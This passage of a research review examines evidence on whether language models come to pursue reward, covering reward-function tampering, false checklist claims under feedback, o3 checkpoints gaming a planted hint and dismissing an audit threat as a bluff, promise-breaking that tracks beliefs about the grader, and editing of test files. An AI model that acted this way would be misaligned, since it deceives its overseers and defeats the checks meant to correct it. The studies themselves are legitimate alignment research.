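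Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, for a total of 108. They also trained agents in mazes that contained a worthless second object, which brought the total to 298. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared as training goals. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes to see which object the agent reached first.

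Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young scored each object with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the calculation.

Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Agents preferred crosses most strongly and the colour black least, which fits earlier findings that image-processing networks of this type tend to classify by shape. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the second goal's new feature was weaker than it would otherwise have been.

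Their model of how these preferences form gives each colour and shape a number, $w_i$. The value of an object is the sum of the numbers for its features, and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Training on a goal with features $\phi$ (a list with 1 for each feature the goal has and 0 for the rest) raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level $T$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the result is

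$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

If $T = 4$ and an agent starts with every number at zero, training on a red cross has to add 4 in total, so red and cross get 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training has to add only 2 more, split equally, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1. Cross stays at 2 because no cross appeared in the second stage. An agent trained only on the red ring would have ended with 2 for red and 2 for ring.

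This small calculation reproduces all three effects in the two-stage agents. It also predicts that the agent will now value a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, and so prefer its old goal to the one it was just trained on.

The full model includes a matrix that lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 10 numbers to describe each agent, whose network has 4.8 million weights, and 57 fitted settings shared across all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

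These results fit Turner's account well. Training strengthened responses to what was in the image when the reward came, and the agents ended up with preferences about colours and shapes. But the study did not test for reward-seeking, and the model has no number that could represent an interest in reward. An agent that sought reward and remembered both of its training goals might also go to a cross, because it never met one in the second stage and so would have no evidence that crosses had stopped giving reward. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per training sequence, using one type of network and one kind of task.

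Unlike the maze agents, the recurrent agents observed their rewards and faced rewards that changed between episodes. Neither set of experiments includes an agent that observes its reward while the rewarded object stays the same, which is the case Hubinger's proposal would most usefully cover. Such an agent could do perfectly well while ignoring the observed reward, so any tendency to follow it would reveal more than the same tendency in a bandit task.

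### Agents with no concept of reward

A maze agent that learned to seek crosses had no concept of a grader that training could strengthen. The result supports Turner's argument for the kind of system he had in mind, but it is very weak evidence about language models.

The failure of the bandit agents without a reward input is similarly limited as evidence about language models. Background knowledge could not have helped the agents find a randomly placed arm, whereas a language model can often guess its graders' tastes from what it has read.

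Brown and Young hope their work will help to explain how multi-stage training shapes the values of frontier models. If we extend their formula that far, it suggests what a pre-existing concept might change. For example, a series of tasks might each have one feature of their own and one feature common to them all, again with $T = 4$. The common feature would have a value of 2 after the first task, 3 after the second and 3.5 after the third, while the new features would get 2, 1 and 0.5. Whatever is common to all the rewarded tasks gradually comes to dominate, and the feature specific to each new task gets less value.

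For a maze network, the common feature has to be something in the picture. For a language model, it could be "this is what the grader will reward" or "this is what the user asked for", and the formula would favour both equally. The first would give the same result as Meinke's hypothesis about diverse training. Which one grows faster depends on how readily the model already represents each one, and experiments on agents that start from random weights can't measure this.

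## Experiments that put scores or grading rules in a language model's context

A language model can often guess how a grader will mark its work, so keeping the reward out of its inputs removes only part of what it knows about the grading. Researchers can test how much the withheld information matters by supplying it. Some have given models their scores or stated in the prompt which outputs earn reward, and others have left the code that computes the reward where a model can edit it.

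### Reward code that the model can edit

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tests whether a model that learns to cheat in minor ways will go on to tamper with its own reward. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with users' political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it a task it was never trained on, in which it had a version of its own training code and could rewrite the function that computed its reward. They told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans.

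The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and concealed this in 7. Turner's figure of 8 trials, given earlier, is close to the number of concealed edits but far below the total number of edits. A comparison model trained to be helpful, but not trained on the cheating tasks, never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials.

Anthropic calls tampering "extremely rare" but also describes the result as "an appreciable increase". The model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. Someone who doubts that models pursue reward can point out that this rate is low, given that the researchers had rewarded the model for dishonesty and left the code open to editing. Someone more worried can point to the increase over a model without that training, which never tampered in 100,000 trials. That suggests a true rate of at most about 3 in 100,000, which would produce about one edit in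 32,768 trials, so the training in cheating did make tampering more common.

The low rate is also less reassuring if training continues, because training can reinforce tampering that occurs in even one trial in 730. The count is therefore good evidence of how this model behaved, but weak evidence of how it would behave after more training in which tampering was rewarded. Training the model to be harmless made no significant difference to the tampering, and training it not to flatter reduced the tampering substantially but did not end it.

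None of this tests whether hiding the reward helps, because both models had the same access to the reward code. The comparison model left the code alone, so access was not enough to cause tampering. The models differed in the behaviour that earlier training had rewarded.

### Feedback between attempts

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) reused Anthropic's tasks with small changes and varied whether the model received its score. They started from four released OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini), none of which had been trained on the cheating tasks.

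In one task, a user who hopes to get into a graduate programme asks the model to rate some poems. The poems are bad, but the model succeeds only if it gives them at least 3 out of 5. In another task, which has an easier and a harder version, the user asks whether everything on a checklist for an expensive training run is complete. Some items are incomplete, but the model gets a reward of 1 if it claims that everything is complete, and −1 otherwise. In the last task, the user asks how many episodes of reinforcement learning there have been. No file contains the answer, but the folder contains the reward function and a small test that detects changes to it.

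In the ordinary version of each task, the model makes only one attempt. In the feedback version, it receives its reward after each attempt, but its weights do not change. If the reward is too low, the model also receives an instruction to reflect on how to improve, then tries again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never made the false claim in about 10,000 single attempts, while GPT-4o made it in 0.2 percent of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1 percent. With feedback, GPT-4o-mini made the claim in 2 percent of 512 runs, and the rates for the three other models rose to as much as 97 percent, although each o1 model had only 32 runs. More capable models generally needed fewer attempts to start cheating.

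Repeated attempts would raise these figures even without feedback, but not enough to explain them. GPT-4o-mini's results are consistent with a true rate of at most about 3 in 10,000 per attempt. Even at that rate, ten independent attempts would produce the false claim in 0.3 percent of runs, not 2 percent.

However, the feedback combined a score with an instruction. A model that honestly reported an incomplete checklist received a score of −1 and an instruction to think about how to do better, although no honest answer could have scored higher. The instruction alone might have led the model to change its report, just as an employee might change a truthful report after a manager rejects it and asks for another attempt. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to give one group of models only the score and another only the instruction.

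McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested whether feedback changes what a model learns in training. They used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning that collects a model's successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini worked through the tasks in order, using either single attempts or up to five attempts with feedback. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens. The tests after training always used single attempts without feedback, so they measured what the model had learned in its weights.

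Two of the three single-attempt runs ended early because they produced fewer than ten successful examples of cheating on the easier checklist task. The trained model later rewrote its reward function at least once in two of the three feedback runs, but never in the single-attempt runs. Such rewrites were very rare, and McKee-Reid and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about full-scale training from such small experiments.

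This is the most direct evidence so far that a visible score can affect what training produces, by helping the model find behaviour it would otherwise almost never try. GPT-4o-mini was in the same position as Turner's raspberry-collecting agent until the feedback led it to the false claim. Its successful attempts could then serve as training data, and after training on them, it could cheat without a score in its context.

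Hiding the score made cheating harder to discover, but it didn't stop cheating from spreading once training had a few examples to reinforce. The single-attempt run that did get further found 19 examples of cheating on the easier checklist task without feedback. After training on them, the model made the false claim on the harder version in about 85 percent of attempts.

### A stray field that names the rewarded answer

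A grading rule in the prompt can influence a model's first attempt, unlike a score, which arrives after an attempt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), the user asks for an even number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn reward. The gaming rate is how often the model answers with an odd number.

The researchers compared the released version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with two checkpoints, copies saved early and late in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The late checkpoint gamed more often than both the early one and the released model, and this held when the researchers reworded the instructions.

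To test whether the model follows any conspicuous hint, the researchers renamed the field. They found that the model was responding to what the field meant. It followed the hint increasingly often over the course of training when the field was called "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss".

The late checkpoint also used the field when decoding it took a lot of work. The researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language with eight symbols. The model decoded it by reasoning alone, then gave the rewarded answer.

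Warnings reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it, or that an audit was almost certain. In another version, the model was told that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it concluded that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that the threat was therefore a bluff.

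Readers disagreed about what kind of motive this revealed. One compared the set-up to an honest test of the kind Redwood describes, and thought only a model that sought almost nothing but reward on the current episode would reveal itself this way. The reply was that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted the odd number. It also had little reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving, because it had not yet been through safety training. A model with hidden long-term aims might have picked up the same habit, since pursuing reward directly works well in this kind of training.

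The released model's lower rate is just as hard to interpret. Safety training may have made the model less likely to seek reward, or taught it to recognise this kind of test. According to the same reply, the second explanation is more likely for at least some cases, because o3 often writes at length about alignment tests when it declines to follow the hint. Nobody had yet tested whether those remarks affect its answer.

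Another possible, simpler explanation is that the model treats the field as one more instruction. Language models learn to use everything in their prompts, and this prompt contains two conflicting requests. The renaming test does not rule this out, because a field that penalizes odd numbers is consistent with the user's request. But instruction-following alone does not easily explain why gaming rises during training, since the late checkpoint was worse than the early one at following ordinary instructions.

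### Obeying the prompt, or distrusting it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from the same o3 training run. The researchers gave each model a short Python exercise with a note saying that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. One of the choices was between single and double quotation marks, which work equally well in Python. The researchers then swapped the preferences and measured how much each model's style followed the grader's preference. If a model used double quotes 80 percent of the time when the grader preferred them and 30 percent when users did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

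Both checkpoints sided with the grader whichever part of the prompt contained the note, but the late checkpoint did not do so more consistently than the early one. With the note in the user's message, the early checkpoint's gap was 56 points against users and 50 against leadership, and the late checkpoint's was 69 and 48. With the note in the system or developer message, which developers normally use for their own instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Højmark and colleagues then tried five other tests, including a version of the odd-and-even task. The early checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

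The upward trend in the toy environment therefore does not hold for rules in prompts in general. By contrast, beliefs instilled by training influenced the late checkpoint more than the early one.

Højmark and colleagues think the prompts fail as a measure mainly because models recognise them as tests. In one transcript, a model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that. In another, the model treats the stated grader preference as a trap and follows leadership instead. The experiment would count the first model's answer as evidence against reward-seeking, even though the model was trying to get a high grade. So a small gap could come from a model that ignores graders or from one that reasons about them carefully.

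Results for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, show how unstable the measurement can be. With the note in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 40 points over users and 19 over leadership. The researchers then added a one-line label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug, which tends to make models think about whether they are being tested. The gaps became −5 and −9, so the model now seemed slightly opposed to the grader.

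Models can also follow a stated grading rule because the prompt tells them to prioritise it. To check that their method worked, Højmark and colleagues instructed the checkpoints to maximise the grader's reward at all costs, and the models adopted the grader's style. When instructed to please users or leadership instead, they adopted that group's style. The late checkpoint shifted less even under these direct instructions, which fits its lower score on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following. Some of its smaller gaps may therefore reflect weaker instruction-following in general rather than a weaker tendency to seek reward.

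Many models ignored the note unless they were also instructed to consider everyone's preferences. This makes it even harder to apply the gaps to ordinary use, where that instruction is absent.

A model might rely more on a number it has received reliably throughout training than on an unexpected note. These experiments introduced the grading rule only after training, so they provide little evidence about that case.

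### Gaming a reward that never enters the prompt

Experiments with a visible reward cannot establish what happens when the reward is hidden. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, although their terminology can give the opposite impression. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, for language models to play as text. Some of the puzzles have an "observed reward", which training uses, and a "hidden reward", which measures what the designers want and never affects training.

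Çağatan and Zhao describe the observed reward as what the agent perceives, but their prompts do not include it. The model receives a map, the symbol that marks its position, a list of permitted moves, and a short history of earlier maps and moves. Both rewards are unobserved under the three conditions set out at the start.

In the Boat Race puzzle, arrows mark the direction of travel around a track, and the agent earns reward for crossing each arrow the right way. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned to step back and forth. The two larger sizes reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, where steady laps would have earned nearly 50.

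None of these policies received a score as input, so hiding the reward did not prevent them from gaming it. They could have learned the exploit as a reflex, without thinking about reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the puzzle, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained models got by going back and forth. A model skilled at pursuing reward would therefore have had no reason to prefer the exploit. The trained models probably settled on it because they found it first, much as Geodesic's model predicts when two behaviours earn about the same reward.

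In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty in the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward, which represents the designers' standard, applies the penalty in both cases. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about −62 on both measures. Late in training, its observed reward was about 40 and its hidden reward about 25. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap that opened between the two as the model learned to take the shortcut, but the hidden reward also rose by almost 90 points because the model learned to reach the goal.

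A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. A longer history of past moves made no difference, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes.

The tests of untrained models are weaker evidence about reward, because those models had never received a score or been updated on the puzzles. In one puzzle, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score by walking onto a tile that could shut it down, but it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. In Boat Race, another version of Qwen3 raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so much of its original failure came from not knowing the task.

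Running the missing comparison in the gridworlds would take little compute. Researchers could train one set of policies with the latest reward in the prompt and another without it, and compare how soon each set learns the exploit. They could then run Hubinger's test on the first set by changing the reward shown in the prompt after training while leaving the map unchanged.

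## Experiments on what a model has learned about reward before training

A model can treat a grading rule in its prompt as another instruction, or as a sign that it is being tested. It has less reason to discount what it learned in training, such as which company made it. Several groups have therefore changed what a model has learned about reward, graders or AI systems, then tested it on tasks whose prompts omit that information. These experiments address the objection about pretraining more directly than putting a score in the context does.

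### How to change what a model has read

Synthetic document finetuning imitates the way a language model learns facts during pretraining. Researchers describe a fictional world in which some statement is true. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and internal memos. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text. The documents are not in the model's context during the tests, so anything it uses from them has to come from its weights.

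Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which beliefs implanted this way behaved much like real knowledge. Models applied them to loosely related tasks, held on to them under hostile questioning, and represented them internally much as they represent true facts. In the first experiments by Højmark and colleagues, however, models answered direct questions about the implanted facts correctly but often ignored them while writing code. The researchers made the facts more prominent by dropping two parts of the usual procedure meant to stop models from mentioning implanted facts where they don't belong.

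### Documents about models that game their reward

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* to test whether training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it more likely to do it. They generated two sets of documents, each describing a different fictional world. In one, Anthropic's model Claude always does what the user intends and never games its reward. In the other, Claude wants above all to maximise its reward and games it at every opportunity. Both sets used reward and machine learning terms about equally often, and neither included a demonstration of a model gaming a task.

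After this training, the researchers gave the models slightly leading requests, such as one for a social media strategy that would be judged only on predicted engagement. A separate classifier checked the responses for gaming. In the largest model, the documents about a reward-hungry Claude raised the rate of gaming from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and those about a well-behaved Claude lowered it to 3.5 percent. A version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, changed in the same way. In each of two other models, one of the two sets of documents had no effect. Some of the criteria were vague, such as whether a text used pretentious language, so the starting rates probably include some responses that weren't gaming.

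The effect on the models' reasoning was larger. The largest model reasoned about getting reward in 0.5 percent of its responses at first, and in 7.3 percent after training on documents about the reward-hungry Claude. Even the documents about the well-behaved Claude raised this to 2.2 percent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to passages that describe following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. That version of the model gamed its tasks less even though it reasoned about reward more often, so how a model behaves when it reasons about its grader depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

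A change from 0.5 to 7.3 percent could have a large effect on later training. In the worked case based on Meinke's equations, a policy that starts by reasoning about reward in 0.5 percent of episodes needs about 240 tasks before that reasoning takes over, while one that starts at 7.3 percent needs about 15. The equations are too simple for these numbers to apply to a real model, but they give a sense of scale. Hiding the reward would have to make such reasoning about fifteen times rarer to cancel the effect of the documents.

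Ordinary post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, removed the worst effects. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude tried to overwrite the function testing its code in 0.09 percent of coding tasks, compared with 0.02 percent for a model trained on neither set of documents. Every realistic form of post-training reduced that rate to zero or to within the margin of error. Milder effects sometimes remained, such as a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics.

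Another experiment suggests that the effect of earlier training text can persist without being visible. Hu and colleagues started with models that all rarely reasoned about reward after supervised training in helpfulness. They then trained these models by reinforcement learning, with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more afterward, but those trained earlier on text about the reward-hungry Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest. The grader applied the same standard to every model, so the difference came from the earlier text.

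This is good evidence that training text can influence the results of later reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge about reward. The documents described Claude itself as the reward maximiser, so the models may have been imitating that character. The researchers also used far more text on the subject than a model's training data would normally contain, placed it all at the end of pretraining, and presented the work as preliminary.

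In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used documents on a different subject, what reward models prefer. They taught a model that reward models have certain biases and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others that it hadn't been trained to exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite this as closely related to their own method, because the model generalised from beliefs about what earns reward to behaviour that fits those beliefs.

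A collection of reflexes cannot explain this result, because the model had never practised exploiting this bias and so could not have formed a reflex for it. It must have combined something it had read with a more general habit of producing what reward models score highly. However, the researchers had deliberately reinforced that habit, so the study would not count towards Turner's prediction about reward optimizers that arise without such intervention. The study also does not show whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same habit.

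### Why the grader needs an opponent

Højmark and colleagues tried to measure that habit in models that nobody had trained to have it. To avoid the problem of imitation, they generated documents that described what graders and other parties prefer but not how AI models respond. They then checked whether the models' behaviour changed with their beliefs.

Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, over for-loops, which do it step by step. If the model starts to write more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But graders are supposed to reward good code, so the model may instead have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer.

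It spoiled their first attempts. They had trained several test models, each to please one party, and expected each model to respond mainly to documents about that party. Instead, every model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents were about. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that a fictional European regulation required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

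The solution was to give the grader an opponent with the opposite preference. If a model has learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, it can no longer write comprehensions in the belief that both will be pleased. The researchers train two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that the opposing party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's work shows the feature, then

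$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the opposing party. A model influenced by neither would have a gap of zero, even if it strongly favored comprehensions for other reasons, because that preference would raise both rates equally. If the model uses comprehensions more often just because the documents mention them, that effect cancels out too.

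The comparison is fair only if the documents about the two parties are equally persuasive. Each copy trained on about 4,600 documents per party. The two sets differed in total length by at most about 500 tokens and were written in a similar tone. Some bias could remain, because it may be easier to believe that a grader checks quotation marks than that the leadership of a large company cares about them.

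### The gap across the o3 training run

The researchers mainly applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run used in the prompt experiments, before any safety training. The documents covered three choices of coding style and four parties: OpenAI's grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law as a control that a coding model has little reason to care about. The researchers tested every pair of parties in both directions, which took 36 finetuned models for each checkpoint, and ran the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

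The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opponent was users, leadership or European law. When two of these other parties opposed each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoint were just better at acting on whatever it had read, the gaps between users and leadership should have grown as well.

The rise was clear and nearly steady on short Python exercises and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, one of which used more realistic programming problems. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed. Models may seek reward less on those two sets, or may not recall the documents while working on them. The researchers also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or had more chances to recall them because they reasoned for longer. They concluded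 that neither explanation, nor several others, adequately accounted for the rise.

These results come from one training run of one model family. Within that run, they answer the question that Marks and colleagues left open, because nobody was trying to teach o3 to please graders. They are also directly relevant to hiding the reward, because the models acted on what they had read about a grader even though the prompts contained neither a score nor any mention of which style the grader preferred. Reinforcement learning had made the models more inclined to do this.

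### Honesty that depends on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, a coding agent needs a tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the agent promises never to use it.

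The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its grader gap was 87 − 9 = 78 points. The early checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

The researchers prefer to measure gaps in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are

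$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 97 to 99 percent is much larger than one from 50 to 52 percent, because the first triples the odds and the second raises them by 8 percent. The gap is logit(0.87) − logit(0.09), or about 4.2, for the late checkpoint and about 0.75 for the early one. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one.

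The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. So the model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended on its beliefs about the grader. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

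A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will run unit tests, makes the promise and breaks it.

The 9 percent figure suggests that developers could make such a model more honest by convincing it that its grader rewards honesty. But the effect would last only as long as the model believed this and expected a grader to be present.

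### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance how strongly o3 seeks reward, so the researchers also tested the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the new training moved it towards users on every set.

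A more independent check used versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. If learning to cheat had made them more responsive to graders in general, their grader gaps should have grown. In the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

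The documents in this test contained nothing about editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change how it builds lists, so training that rewarded cheating seems to have strengthened a much broader tendency to do what graders reward. Even the original gpt-oss-120b, which had received none of Redwood's training, showed a 33-point gap.

The finetuning also changed the cheating models, which makes the comparison less clean. After finetuning, the gpt-oss-120b cheater that Redwood had supplied edited test files only 2 percent of the time, no more often than the original model. It still cheated more than the original in another way, passing an impossible test (one that contradicts another test of the same code) in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the original.

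Chance differences between training runs seem too small to explain the main results. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, the rates differed by at most 6 points, although the samples overlapped heavily. Finding little or no gap in a new model would be harder to interpret, because the method took a lot of adjustment before it worked. It could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to influence it.

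### An existing sense of success and failure

Models learn more from pretraining than facts about graders. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied what reward does inside a model when the task has as few associations as possible. They built a maze of tiles marked with emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral. One emoji earned a positive reward and another a negative one, while each step on the rest of the path earned a very small penalty. The main model had 4 billion parameters. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reproduces an example prompt, which gives the model its location and the contents of the four neighbouring tiles, but no score.

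After training, the researchers took the model's average internal activity on runs that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracted its average on other runs. This gave them a direction in the space of the model's activity. They did the same for the punished emoji, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

Adding the punished direction to the model's activity during unrelated tasks made the model less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests. The model also fell into loops of self-doubt, repeatedly interrupting sound reasoning to announce a mistake. Adding the rewarded direction had roughly the reverse effects. The same scale also tracked whether the model had answered maths questions correctly.

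All of these steering effects appeared in copies of the model that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that pretraining, rather than reinforcement learning, created the scale, which represents how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals, and that the maze training connected two meaningless emoji to it. Africa's *functional-wellbeing*, which replicates and extends the study, also found that the two directions became nearly opposite as the model learned.

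This resembles the process that the objection to Turner describes, in which reinforcement learning strengthens a concept the model already has. But the concept here is success, which is much broader than reward or a grader's approval. A model that learns to treat a certain tile as good fits Turner's account just as well. The results also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning, so they don't depend on a reward.

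Williams finds no evidence that the model uses the scale to update its behaviour within a task or to compare moves before choosing one. The scale is also only weakly related to the model's representation of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Developers can keep the score out of a model's context, but the experiment suggests that the model will probably still represent whether it has done well. Choi and colleagues could similarly read a forecast of the score from a model's hidden states.

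### Taking text about AI out of pretraining

If some pretraining text makes a model more likely to seek reward, developers could change that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for misaligned behaviour in general in *Alignment Pretraining*. The team, led from Geodesic Research, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

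For one model, a blocklist filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data. Two other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

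The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one group of scenarios, while the other group was held out to test whether the effect generalised. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

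| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the 45 percent for ordinary text is not evidence of a general preference for misbehaviour. Filtering lowered the score, but adding good examples lowered it far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should act in such situations, whereas the added documents often described an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

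The advantage of the good examples lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary pretraining. However, this post-training used example conversations and comparisons between pairs of responses, and did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where anticipating a grader would raise a model's reward the most.

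Filtering lowered the average score on seven standard benchmarks only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. Those benchmarks mostly cover general knowledge, reasoning and maths, so the scores would hardly reflect the loss of knowledge about AI. That loss would matter more to a commercial developer, because many customers want help building or using AI systems. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot apply it to an existing model. Training each of these small models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, and a frontier model would take vastly more.

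Adding documents takes less compute because it works late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra stage, the final 1 percent of training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout. The average benchmark score fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the version.

To apply this to reward-seeking, a developer might add documents about AI systems that notice a flaw in their grader and do the task properly anyway. The nearest test is Hu and colleagues' documents about a well-behaved Claude, which reduced gaming but increased reasoning about reward. This approach would therefore probably change how a model uses its knowledge of graders without making it think about graders less.

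A stricter test of the objection would measure reward-seeking in a model that had never read about AI, which Hu, Højmark, Tice and their colleagues did not do. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues would be a natural starting point, although its developers deliberately left in some basic knowledge of AI. Researchers could train it and its unfiltered counterpart with the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a flawed grader, then compare how often each exploits the flaws.

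The grader gap would be harder to measure, because the documents the method relies on would teach the filtered model what a grader is. The researchers would have to finish the reinforcement learning before introducing those documents. If the filtered model then sided with the grader as strongly as its unfiltered twin, text about AI could not have caused this tendency. The tendency might instead have come from ordinary text about exams and judges, which a filter aimed at AI would not remove.

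## What is seen in the training of frontier models

The o3 checkpoints that responded to planted beliefs about a grader had also started to write about graders unprompted. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked this behavior through the same training run.

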